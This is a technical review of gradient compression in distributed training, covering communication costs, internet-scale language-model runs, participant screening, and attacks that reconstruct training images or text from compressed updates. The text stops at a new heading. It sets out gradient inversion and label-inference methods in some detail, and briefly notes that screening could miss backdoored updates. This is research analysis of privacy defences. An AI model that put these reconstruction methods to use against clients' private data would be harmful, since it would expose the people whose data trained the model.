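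A count sketch also stores sums, in a small table of cells. In each row of the table, a hash function assigns every gradient entry to one cell and gives it a plus or minus sign, and the cell stores the signed total. For example, if the first and third entries of the gradient (0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2) share a cell, with signs plus and minus, the cell stores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Reading back the first entry gives 1.0, which is close, but reading back the third gives −1.0, which is far off. Other rows group the entries differently, so taking the median over the rows removes most of these errors for large entries, but small entries are lost in the noise. With one 32-bit cell for every ten weights, the sketch uses 3.2 bits per entry.

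Adding the sketches of several gradients gives the sketch of their sum. *FetchSGD* (2020) uses this to keep the momentum and the error memory on the server, as sketches, instead of on the clients. This suits phones that take part only once, since they would have no later round in which to send a remainder they had stored.

| Compressor | Bits per entry | What it loses | Does it reveal positions? | Can the server add messages without unpacking them? |
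|---|---|---|---|---|
| signSGD | 1 | The size of every entry | No, the client sends every entry | Only as vote counts, which need more bits |
| QSGD, four levels | About 4 | Precision | Only which entries rounded to zero | No, each client has its own scale |
| Random-k | $32k/d$ with a shared seed | Every entry not drawn | Yes, but they do not depend on the data | Yes, if all clients draw the same positions |
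| Top-k | $(32 + \text{position bits})\,k/d$ | Small entries, which error feedback only delays | Yes, and they depend on the data | No, each client sends different positions |
| PowerSGD | $32r(n+m)/(nm)$ | Directions outside the chosen $r$ | No | Yes |
| Count sketch | $32 \times \text{cells}/d$ | Small entries | Not directly, but the receiver can estimate which entries are large | Yes |

A server that can work with sums of clients' updates can use secure aggregation, which works well with PowerSGD and count sketches but poorly with top-k.

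### When compression saves time

A high compression ratio does not guarantee faster training. Suppose that an update contains $S$ bits, the link carries $B$ bits per second, compression divides the size by $c$, and packing and unpacking take $t$ seconds. Compression saves time only if

$$t + \frac{S}{cB} < \frac{S}{B}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad B < \frac{S}{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

ResNet-50's gradient is about 780 megabits. If compressing and decompressing it took 20 milliseconds, compression would help on any link slower than about 39 gigabits per second. Many datacentre links are faster than that, but on a home connection the processing time hardly matters.

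Two common practices reduce the advantage of compression. Many clusters already send 16-bit numbers, which halves the break-even speed. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) criticises studies that compare compressors with a 32-bit baseline, and argues that the proper measure is the time needed to reach a given accuracy. Clusters also start sending the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of earlier layers, so part of the transfer adds no time even without compression. In *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems*, Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared compression with well-optimised ordinary training in more than 200 typical datacentre set-ups, and found that compression was faster in only six.

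PowerSGD has done better than most in such comparisons. *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PowerSGD's developers cut communication time by 54% and total training time by 24% on ResNet-18, with accuracy within one percentage point of the uncompressed run. Total time typically falls by a smaller percentage than communication time because compression doesn't reduce the time spent computing.

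Another drawback of sparse messages is that each client's traffic grows with the number of clients, $N$. An all-reduce passes about $2S$ bits through each client's link regardless of $N$. With top-k, each client receives every other client's message, which totals $(N-1)S/c$ bits. Sparse messages therefore stop saving traffic when $N$ reaches about $2c$. At a compression ratio of $c = 277$, that is around 550 clients, or half as many against a 16-bit baseline. *DeToNATION* (2025) identifies this exchange of messages as a main practical limitation of DeMo, a sparse method for language models.

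### What language-model projects use

Projects that train language models over slow links combine compression with less frequent communication. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each client takes many local steps with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The client then sends the change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient. DiLoCo averages these changes and applies momentum again to the average. This reduces the number of messages, but each message still has one entry per weight. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, sent DiLoCo updates at 8 bits per entry every 100 steps, which is 400 times less data than sending a 32-bit gradient at every step.

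*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) instead sends small messages at every step. Each client keeps its own momentum and splits it into blocks of 64 by 64 entries. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses on images, and sends the $k$ largest coefficients from each block. It then subtracts some or all of what it sent from the momentum, so the momentum also serves as the error memory. Each position in a DeMo message refers to a wave pattern across 4,096 entries rather than to a single weight.

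When Peng and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model, DeMo with $k = 16$ sent 55 MB per step, against 2,417 MB for AdamW, and scored slightly higher on the benchmarks. They got better results when each client, after sending a value, subtracted only a fifth of it from its memory. Most of the value then stays in memory, so successive messages partly repeat old data. Deep Gradient Compression instead clears an entry completely once it is sent.

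SparseLoCo combines both savings. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that simply adding top-k to DiLoCo works badly. Their solution was to remove DiLoCo's extra momentum and let the error memory do its job:

$$e \leftarrow \beta e + \Delta, \qquad \text{send } Q(\text{top-}k(e)), \qquad e \leftarrow e - Q(\text{top-}k(e)).$$

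Here $\Delta$ is the client's weight difference after its local steps, and $Q$ rounds the chosen values to 2 bits. With $\beta = 0.95$, a contribution that remains unsent for 14 rounds shrinks to about half its size. SparseLoCo therefore gradually reduces the weight of old contributions, while momentum in Deep Gradient Compression increases the weight of unsent gradients.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods using eight clients and a model with 512 million parameters. Each client's total communication is the size of a message multiplied by the number of messages.

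| Method | One message | Messages | Total sent | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, every step | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of entries | 5.45 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

The denser version of SparseLoCo nearly matches AdamW with about 890 times less traffic, but the sparser version does worse than DiLoCo. DeMo's result is hard to reconcile with its developers' finding that it equals or beats AdamW, and its loss rose to 2.86 when the clients sent four times as many entries. Each team found its own method to be the best, and DeMo may have been less suited to the settings of this comparison.

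The same experiments compared compressors from different families under DiLoCo without the extra momentum, always with error feedback. Rounding to 2 bits made no visible difference, sending a random 6.25% of the entries slightly worsened the result, and top-k improved it. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the error memory acts as the missing momentum. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) has since applied SparseLoCo separately to each part of a model split across machines.

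### Runs over the internet

Several teams have used these methods to train whole language models on machines connected by the internet. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Run | Parameters and training text | What machines exchange | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion; 1 trillion tokens | DiLoCo updates, every 100 steps | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion; 1.2 trillion tokens | DeMo messages, every step | Approved participants |
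| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion; 100–200 billion tokens | DeMo messages, every round | Anyone |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion tokens | SparseLoCo updates, every 30 steps | Anyone, though the project expected eight B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion; 500 billion tokens | 5% of the weights, every 20 steps | Anyone with suitable hardware, about 60 at a time |

In Covenant-72B, each client sends 64 of every 4,096 entries. Each value takes 2 bits and its position takes 12, so positions make up 86% of the message. The message averages 0.22 bits per entry, 146 times less than sending every entry at 32 bits. Clients also communicate only once every 30 steps, so they send about 4,400 times less than they would by exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step. Lidin and colleagues note that a perfect code would need only about 7.4 bits per position, but they found such codes too slow to be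 worthwhile.

Their reported communication time seems inconsistent with their reported bandwidth. They report an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, with upload limited to 110 megabits per second and download to 500. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed, and downloading 17 of them would take almost nine. The figures roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second. In that case, participants needed connections of several gigabits per second, and an uncompressed upload would have taken about 45 minutes instead of almost six hours.

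### How open runs screen participants

Templar-1B and Covenant-72B both run on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in cryptocurrency, and both use a screening system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it works. A machine called the validator takes a small step along a client's update $\Delta_k$ and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of training data:

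$$\text{score} = L(w) - L(w - \beta\Delta_k)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the trial step. Scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank clients against each other and keeps a running rating.

Paying clients gives them a motive to cheat, and the easiest way is to copy someone else's update, since every client can read them all. The validator therefore assigns each client its own portion of the data. An honest update should lower the loss more on that portion than on other data, but a copied one should not. The validator also runs quicker checks to penalise updates that arrive late or have the wrong format, and clients whose copy of the model has fallen behind.

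Gauntlet leaves openings for an attacker. In Templar-1B, validators could test only five clients per round, but updates from the 15 top-rated clients went into the model, so at least ten of those updates had no loss test that round. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour and that a client can send one damaging update before its rating falls. To limit the damage, they scale all updates to the same length and use only the sign of the combined update. They say the scaling greatly reduced the influence of faulty clients but give no figures. Their simulations included a client that trained on extra data and one that was three rounds behind, but no deliberate attacker. A backdoor would be especially hard to catch with the loss test because it need not raise the loss on ordinary text.

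For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues (2026) report that an average of 24.4 clients submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The other updates failed a check, looked poor or copied, or fell outside the limit of 20 contributors. Lidin and colleagues do not say how many clients were malicious, and they report no security test. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, propose another system on Bittensor that pays participants, each of whom holds only part of the model.

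Avraham and colleagues also divided their model, Pluralis-8B, among the participants training it. They had used PowerSGD in an earlier run, Node0, and found that the main delay came from waiting for an exchange at every step, not from the size of the messages. In the new run, machines holding the same part of the model train separately and average 5% of their weights every 20 steps. They all average the same positions, so this is random-k with shared positions, applied to weights instead of gradients. Each weight is averaged once every 400 steps, and the averaging traffic is 400 times smaller than if the machines exchanged every weight at every step. The machines also compress the intermediate results 100-fold before passing them from one part of the model to the next.

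Most of the screening happens before a machine joins. A central service checks that the machine has enough memory, a fast connection and an unmodified copy of the software, then gives it a signed credential that the other machines can verify. The service admitted 208 of 612 applicants, counted by internet address. Outsiders could hold only the middle parts of the model, and only the organisers' own machines computed the averages.

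Once inside, a participant has more room to cheat than in Gauntlet, because no validator tests whether its weights lower the loss. The average also counts each machine's weights in proportion to the number of training samples it reports, so someone who defeated the software check could gain influence by overstating that number. Avraham and colleagues tested the averaging by disconnecting up to five contributors mid-round, and the remaining machines continued almost undisturbed, but none of these tests included a machine that stayed connected and sent false weights.

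## Does compression stop an attacker from reconstructing training data from an update?

Compression makes it harder to reconstruct training data from an update but does not reliably prevent it. The first tests suggested that a client could protect a photograph by dropping about a fifth of its gradient's entries. Later attacks recovered recognisable images from updates that kept only 5% of the entries, or only the entries' signs. These attacks worked because they accounted for the compression or used general knowledge of what images look like to infer the missing information.

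### Guessing an image from its gradient

A server can recover the input almost directly from the gradient of the one-layer, squared-error model, but not from the gradient of a deep network. However, the server has the deep network's weights, so it can compute the gradient that any image would produce and compare it with the one the client sent.

Gradient inversion turns this comparison into a search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from random noise $x'$ with a random label $y'$ and adjust both to minimise

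$$D(x', y') = \left\| \nabla_w L(x', y'; w) - g \right\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $g$ is the client's gradient. This is like ordinary training with the roles reversed, since the weights stay fixed and the input changes. On faces, house numbers and other small pictures, the finished guesses were almost identical to the originals. The attack also recovered sentences from BERT, a language model, by searching over the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network and then looking up the nearest word. It worked on batches of up to eight images, at up to 64 by 64 pixels.

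Later attacks usually work out the label first. With the standard classification loss, the gradient for the output bias of class $i$ is $p_i$, the network's probability for that class, except for the true class, where it is $p_i - 1$. For a single image, the only negative entry therefore identifies the label. Inverting Gradients, a 2020 attack that many studies use as their standard, also compares only the directions of the two gradients and penalizes speckled images.

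### Measuring how close the guess is

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Some researchers convert it to decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10} \text{MSE}$, so a higher PSNR means a better reconstruction. For comparison, pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an attacker who guessed the average colour for every pixel, without using the update, would get an MSE of about 0.06.

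The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images, $a$ and $b$, and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance between the windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained image-recognition network and measures the distance between the network's internal activations. It tends to agree better with human judgement, and a lower value means a closer match.

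For reference, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* that unrelated photographs of the same kind of object had an SSIM of about 0.07 and an LPIPS of about 0.63.

### Why compression first looked like a defence

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways to stop their own attack. Random noise worked only when it was strong enough to cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%. Sending gradients as 16-bit numbers did not stop the attack. Rounding them to 8 bits did, but it cut accuracy to 53.7%.

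Pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, seemed to protect the data with much less loss of accuracy. Removing 1% to 10% of the entries had almost no effect on the attack, removing 20% left visible flaws in the recovered images, and removing more made the images unrecognisable. Deep Gradient Compression removes more than 99% of entries without losing accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues recommended compression as a practical defence.

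The test used a weaker attack than a real attacker would. It compared the full gradient of each guess with the compressed update, treating the zeros in the update as if the true gradient were zero there. The attack therefore moved towards images whose gradients really were zero in those places, unlike the client's image.

### Recovering images from compressed updates

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 values, but an attacker can search for fewer. Yue and colleagues search for a version of the image shrunk by a factor of four in each direction, which has only 3,072 values. They enlarge each guess to compute its gradient. They then sharpen the final result with a neural network they trained to repair degraded ImageNet photographs. The attack needed about 100 steps, while earlier ones had taken 10,000.

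The updates in these experiments came from clients that had made five passes over a batch of 16 images. Inverting Gradients recovered nothing meaningful from them, even without compression. The new attack produced recognisable images both when clients rounded their updates to 3 bits per entry, by ordinary or random rounding, and when they kept only the largest 5% of entries.

It also worked on signs alone, with a change to the comparison. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so it gives a search no direction to follow. Yue and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation and minimised

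$$\left\| \tanh(g') - \text{sign}(g) \right\|^2,$$

where $g'$ is the gradient of the guess. The recovered pictures had lost contrast, because signs carry no magnitudes, but the main object and much of the background were visible. Their average SSIM was only 0.37, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that such scores can understate what a viewer learns. A further version of the attack used an image generator to redraw the results. It produced a robin with roughly the right size, posture and colouring, although its SSIM was only 0.285.

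These experiments gave the attacker some help. Yue and colleagues assumed that it already knew the labels. Their pictures came from LeNet, a small network, although they report consistent results on two larger networks, from which they removed batch normalization. Their evidence on compression is a set of example images, and even the sparsest updates kept 50 times the share of entries that Deep Gradient Compression sends. With photographs of faces, the version of the attack that used an image generator could not reproduce the person's identity.

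### Training a network to undo the compression

An attacker can also train a network to reconstruct examples instead of searching for them. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacking server has data similar to the clients'. The server computes the gradient of each example, compresses it as a client would, and trains a second network to predict the example from the compressed gradient. It then gives this network a real client's compressed gradient. The attacker needs no special formula for each compressor, because the second network learns the effects of compression from examples.

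The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 images with a LeNet of about 15,000 weights. The table gives the MSE for updates computed from a single image. GI-GIP is an older search-based attack that uses an image generator to keep the candidate images realistic.

| Attack | No compression | Signs only | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| GI-GIP | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 |
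| Learning to Invert | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

On the compressed updates, Inverting Gradients did worse than the average-colour score of about 0.06, which requires no attack. Wu and colleagues had adapted both older attacks to compression, for example by comparing only the entries left after pruning, but such simple adjustments were not enough on a network this small.

Learning to Invert did clearly better than guessing the average colour, but 99% pruning still removed much of the detail. Its SSIM fell from 0.845 without compression to 0.378, only slightly better than GI-GIP's 0.346. Its advantage was larger on ResNet-20, which has 270,000 weights, where its SSIM after pruning was 0.349 and GI-GIP's was close to zero. Sign compression gave no protection on ResNet-20, where the error was 0.013 with compression and 0.018 without.

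The attack depends on the extra data. Wu and colleagues used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the attacker's collection and took the victims from the separate test set, so both came from the same source. The attack did nearly as well with 5,000 images, and even with 500 it beat the older attacks on compressed updates. When the attacker had only pictures of other kinds of object, the error was very high. Adding artificial images with realistic statistics lowered it to 0.036 for sign compression and 0.045 for pruning, but the pruning result is no better than GI-GIP's.

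Text was at least as exposed. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify short sentences from the CoLA dataset, and trained a small language model on 16-token passages from Wikipedia. In both cases they froze the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, because its gradient would have revealed the words directly. The table shows the percentage of tokens recovered in the right position. TAG is an older search attack on text. In the last column, the attacker had no real text, only the frequency of each word, so it trained on random strings of words.

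| Data and compression | TAG | Learning to Invert | Learning to Invert, word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, none | 8.4 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| CoLA, signs only | 1.6 | 63.9 | 50.8 |
| CoLA, 99% pruned | 5.7 | 58.9 | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, none | 74.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Wikipedia, signs only | 100.0 | 71.2 | 88.1 |
| Wikipedia, 99% pruned | 34.3 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

Pruning away 99% of BERT's gradient reduced the share of recovered tokens by only three percentage points. In one of the better cases, "the weights made the rope stretch over the pulley" was reconstructed as "the weights kept the rope stretched broke the pulley". Wu and colleagues checked TAG's perfect score on gradient signs, which looks like a mistake, and concluded that their comparison for signs happened to suit this model better than their comparison for full gradients. The language model may be the easier target because its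 training label is the text itself.

Each of these updates came from a single short sequence. Clients that pre-train large language models combine many long sequences over many steps into each update, so the percentages do not carry over to runs such as Covenant-72B. They better reflect a client that fine-tunes a model on a few private messages.

### A study that found strong protection

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They attacked ResNet-18 with and without compression, choosing top-k settings to match the message sizes of PowerSGD at ranks from 1 to 50. The table shows the average SSIM of the reconstructions.

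| Compression | CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.869 |
| PowerSGD, rank 1 | 0.004 | 0.071 |
| Top-k, same size as rank 1 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| PowerSGD, rank 50 | 0.134 | 0.613 |
| Top-k, same size as rank 50 | 0.026 | 0.172 |

With only ten images per setting, small differences in this table mean little, but the drop from the first row is too large to be chance. The choice of attack is a bigger limitation than the sample size. The attack was a standard direction-matching search that did not work well on CIFAR-10 even without compression, where its scores had a mean of 0.345 and a standard deviation of 0.223.

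Li and colleagues also argue that compression must hinder inversion because the attacker's matching loss can no longer reach zero. For the attack they used, this is correct. Top-k leaves the entries it keeps unchanged, so the cosine of the angle between the true gradient $g$ and the message $C(g)$ is $\|C(g)\|/\|g\|$. The client's actual image therefore has a loss of

$$1 - \frac{\|C(g)\|}{\|g\|},$$

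which is above zero whenever compression removes anything. A wrong image could score lower.

But the attacker can compress the gradient of the guess in the same way before comparing. The compressed gradient of the true image then equals the message, so the true image's loss is exactly zero. For example, suppose the one-layer model has weights (1, 2), the label is 4 and the client's input is (3, 1). The gradient is (6, 2), and top-k with $k = 1$ sends (6, 0).

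| Guessed input | Its gradient | Squared distance from the message | Distance after compressing the guess's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the true input | (6, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| (4.65, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1.75) | (6, 5.25) | 27.6 | 0 |

An attacker using the ordinary comparison would prefer (4.65, 0) to the correct answer. Compressing the guess's gradient removes that bias but leaves all three candidates tied, because the message contains only one number and the attacker needs to recover two. The adapted attack will therefore work well only if the message contains enough numbers to rule out the wrong candidates.

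Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, tested two attacks on MNIST digits after pruning 90% of the gradient. The ordinary attack, which compares the guess's full gradient with the pruned one, reached a PSNR of 12.9 decibels, or an MSE of about 0.05. When the attacker pruned the guess's gradient at the same positions, which are visible as zeros in the message, the PSNR rose to 36.1 decibels, or an MSE of about 0.0002.

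In the same test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Luo and colleagues recovered images with an SSIM of 0.69 from updates that kept 10% of their entries, against 0.84 without compression. Li and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.026 at their weakest top-k setting. That setting also kept roughly a tenth of the entries, judging by PowerSGD at rank 50, which sends about 11% as many numbers as the full gradient in ResNet-18's largest layers. The two set-ups differed in other ways, and Luo and colleagues' attack also did much better on uncompressed updates, but most of the protection that Li and colleagues found probably came from the attack they chose.

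A similar adjustment should work against PowerSGD. The client sends the factors $P$ and $Q = M^\top P$, so the attacker can compute the gradient $M'$ of a guessed image and compare $M'^\top P$ with $Q$. The true image again has a loss of zero. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### How many numbers does the attacker need?

Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024) point out in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* that pruning adds no randomness, so exact reconstruction is possible in theory when the client sends more values than its input contains. This helps to explain why similar attacks varied so much in success between studies.

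| Network and compression | Values sent | Values in one image |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 99% pruned | 150 | 3,072 |
| ResNet-20, 99% pruned | 2,700 | 3,072 |
| ResNet-18, 90% pruned | about 1.1 million | 3,072 |
| ResNet-50, Deep Gradient Compression | about 80,000 | 150,528 |

The first two rows are Wu and colleagues' experiments. An attacker cannot determine 3,072 pixels from 150 values, so Learning to Invert must have filled in most of the picture from what it had learned about other images. Consistent with this, its reconstructions kept something of the objects but lost a lot of detail. The third row is Luo and colleagues' setting, where the message contains hundreds of times more values than the image, and comparing only the entries that survived compression was enough to reconstruct the image.

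The last row is an estimate for one 224 by 224 photograph and assumes that the client sends its smallest layers whole. By this count, the photograph is safe at full resolution, but neighbouring pixels are alike, so an attacker could shrink the image as Yue and colleagues did, leaving only 9,408 unknowns. A client with 32 photographs in its batch would be safer, since even the shrunken versions contain about 300,000 values. That client is more exposed at the start of training, because Deep Gradient Compression sends a quarter of the entries during the first stage of warm-up. That is 6.4 million values, which by the same count would be enough to reconstruct 42 photographs at full resolution.

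The number of gradient values an attacker sees is only a rough guide to whether they can reconstruct the training data, because gradient entries are partly redundant and the attacker's search can fail even when only one solution exists. It does suggest that the percentage of values pruned is a poor measure of privacy on its own, since pruning 99% of the gradient of a network with a billion weights still leaves ten million values.

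### Compressors redesigned to protect data

Because ordinary top-k protects poorly, several groups have changed which parts of the gradient a client sends. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Gradient Pruning*, attribute this weak protection to the largest entries. These keep the message close to the true gradient and tend to reveal the label, since the last layer's row for the true class has an unusually large gradient. Their method, dual gradient pruning, removes the largest 5% and the smallest 75% of entries in each layer and sends the remaining 20%.

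Against the Inverting Gradients attack on CIFAR-10, the SSIM was 0.954 without a defence, 0.769 with top-k at the same 20%, and 0.287 with dual pruning. The model's accuracy barely changed (93.4% compared with 93.6%). To match this protection, top-k had to remove more than 95% of the entries, and it lost accuracy. Xue and colleagues also tested a malicious server that inserts an extra layer designed to copy images into the gradient. Both kinds of pruning worked well against this attack, with an SSIM of 0.038 for top-k and 0.051 for dual pruning, but random noise failed.

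Their explanation of why dual pruning works rests on an inequality that they themselves call non-rigorous. If $\varphi(x)$ is the gradient that an image $x$ produces, then approximately

$$\|x - x'\| \ge \frac{\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\|}{\|\partial \varphi(x) / \partial x\|}.$$

They assume that $\varphi(x')$, the gradient of the reconstructed image, equals the pruned message, so removing large entries increases both the numerator and the smallest possible error. This holds for an attacker who tries to match the zeros. An attacker who ignores the missing entries can find an image whose full gradient equals the client's, which makes the numerator zero.

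Luo and colleagues confirmed that this weakness matters in practice. When they applied the same pruning to the gradient of the attacker's guess, the PSNR of MNIST digits protected by dual pruning rose from 9.7 to 35.6. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM was 0.76, slightly worse for the client than the 0.69 they measured for ordinary 90% pruning, which leaves the attacker half as many entries to use.

Chen and colleagues choose which entries to remove based on how strongly each one responds to changes in the input and how much it contributes to lowering the loss. On CIFAR-10, removing 70% of the entries this way gave a better combination of privacy and training progress than ordinary pruning at 90%. They attacked with Inverting Gradients and don't describe a version that masks the gradient of the attacker's guess. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the client has to estimate how sensitive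 every entry is to the input.

Their theory shows the limits of pruning more clearly than their experiments do. For an input with $n$ values, they prove that no attacker's expected squared error can be lower than

$$\frac{n^2}{\mathbb{E}[\text{tr}\,J] + n\lambda}, \qquad \text{tr}\,J = \sum_{i\ \text{sent}} \frac{\|\nabla_x g_i\|^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how much the distribution of the data reveals in advance and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise added to entry $i$. Pruning removes terms from the sum, which helps. But as the noise shrinks to zero, the remaining terms grow without limit and the guaranteed error falls to zero. Under this theorem, pruning without noise guarantees nothing, and a firm guarantee needs some randomness.

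Luo and colleagues' own defence, SVDefense, is a low-rank compressor. The client factorises each layer's gradient into directions ordered by strength and keeps only the strongest. It keeps fewer when a few directions dominate, because this usually means the client's data comes mostly from one or two classes, and such clients proved easier to attack. SVDefense cuts communication time by 24% to 49% but saves less bandwidth than top-k.

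On CIFAR-10, SVDefense lowered the SSIM to 0.14. Luo and colleagues argue that the adaptations that defeated pruning do not apply to it, because truncation changes every entry irreversibly. But the client sends the directions it kept, so an attacker could project the gradient of a guessed image onto them before comparing gradients, and the true image would again have a loss of zero. The message contains less information than the full gradient, but the comparison with pruning would be fairer if it tested both against this kind of attack.

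SVDefense's developers tested it against a trained inversion network in the style of Learning to Invert, using data from the same source as the client's. The reconstructions had an MSE of 0.047 and an SSIM of 0.15. At that MSE, they were not much better than the average colour. The same attack had an MSE of 0.020 against pFGD, another compression-based defence, and 0.029 against Gaussian noise. This is the best evidence for any of the redesigned compressors, although it comes from the method's own developers.

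*CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the gradient entirely. The client generates random directions at right angles to its true gradient, tests which of them reduces the loss most, and sends that one. A model with millions of weights has many such directions, and the message should resemble the private gradient very little. The paper reports better protection than earlier defences against attacks on single images, the easiest case for the attacker.

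Luo and colleagues followed the developers' settings for CENSOR, using it only for the first five epochs (full passes over the data), and then attacked the later, unprotected updates. The PSNR on MNIST rose from 8.2 to 16.4, a much smaller gain than against pruning. Leaving CENSOR on throughout training would also protect the later updates, but it reduced final accuracy by 14% on CIFAR-10 and by 8% to 18% on three other tasks.

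### Updates that contain old gradients

Nearly all practical top-k systems use error feedback, but none of these studies clearly tests it against an attacker. Zhu and colleagues credit error compensation with preserving accuracy under heavy compression, but describe attacks only on freshly pruned gradients. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compress each update on its own. Li and colleagues describe error feedback as a feature of both compressors but don't say whether it was active during the attacks. Luo and colleagues attack the first round, when the error-feedback memory is still empty.

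Dual gradient pruning includes error feedback. Xue and colleagues found that some of their models failed to converge without it, but they do not say in the main text whether the messages they attacked contained values from earlier rounds.

The omission matters because, once a client has been training for a while, each update it sends with Deep Gradient Compression is a sum over hundreds of batches. No single image produces that sum, so it makes little sense to compare it with the gradient of one guessed image, even after the attacker compresses both. Against the attacks in these studies, error feedback would probably protect a long-running client more than sparsity does.

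A server that keeps records could search for all the batches at once, looking for ones whose gradients on the recorded weights add up to the values the client sent. It knows the weights it sent out in every round, and it can work out from the logged positions which rounds each value covers. The client still sends $k$ values per round, so by a simple count the attacker has as many values per batch as before. If the client keeps reusing a small set of images, the number of unknown pixels stays the same while the messages accumulate, so the attacker gets more values per unknown pixel.

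Such a search would have to cover hundreds of rounds and work out which images were in which batch, so it might take too much computation or fail. A phone that takes part only once lacks even that protection because its memory is empty, and most of the successful attacks were tested on this case.

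## What can be inferred from a compressed update without reconstructing the data?

A server that cannot reconstruct a client's photographs from a compressed update can often still tell which classes of image the client holds, and sometimes whether a particular record was in the batch. Compression has to remove much more information to stop these attacks than to stop reconstruction, because a yes-or-no answer is only one bit, while a colour photograph is thousands of numbers.

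Well before Deep Gradient Compression existed, researchers hoped that sharing less of the gradient would protect clients. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2015 scheme by Shokri and Shmatikov that combined noise with sharing only some gradient values, and that kept models accurate when clients shared only 10% of them. In 2019, Melis and colleagues showed that exchanged gradients can reveal properties unrelated to the task. For example, an attacker could infer the race of people in a client's photographs while the model was learning to classify gender.

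### What the positions give away

A top-k message contains values and positions, and the positions alone can identify a client's classes. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class. For a single example, the gradient of row $i$ is

$$(p_i - y_i)\,h,$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, $p_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Suppose an untrained network gives four classes a probability of 0.25 each, and a client's picture of a dog produces $h = (2, 0, 1)$.

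| Row | $p_i - y_i$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.25 | (0.5, 0, 0.25) |
| Dog | −0.75 | (−1.5, 0, −0.75) |
| Bird | 0.25 | (0.5, 0, 0.25) |
| Fish | 0.25 | (0.5, 0, 0.25) |

With $k = 2$, both entries the client sends come from the dog row, so someone who sees only their positions knows the picture shows a dog.

A similar calculation works for a batch divided evenly among $m$ of $C$ classes. If $h$ is similar for every class, the rows for the client's own classes have gradients $C/m - 1$ times as large as the other rows. That factor is 49 for a client with 2 of 100 classes and 4 for a client with 2 of 10. For a client with 5 of 10 it is 1, so the rows can't be told apart by size. Real networks will fit these figures only roughly, but clients with only a few classes should be the most exposed.

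Positions in a language model's input table reveal words in a similar way, a leak that Melis and colleagues also demonstrated.

### Inferring labels from memory accesses

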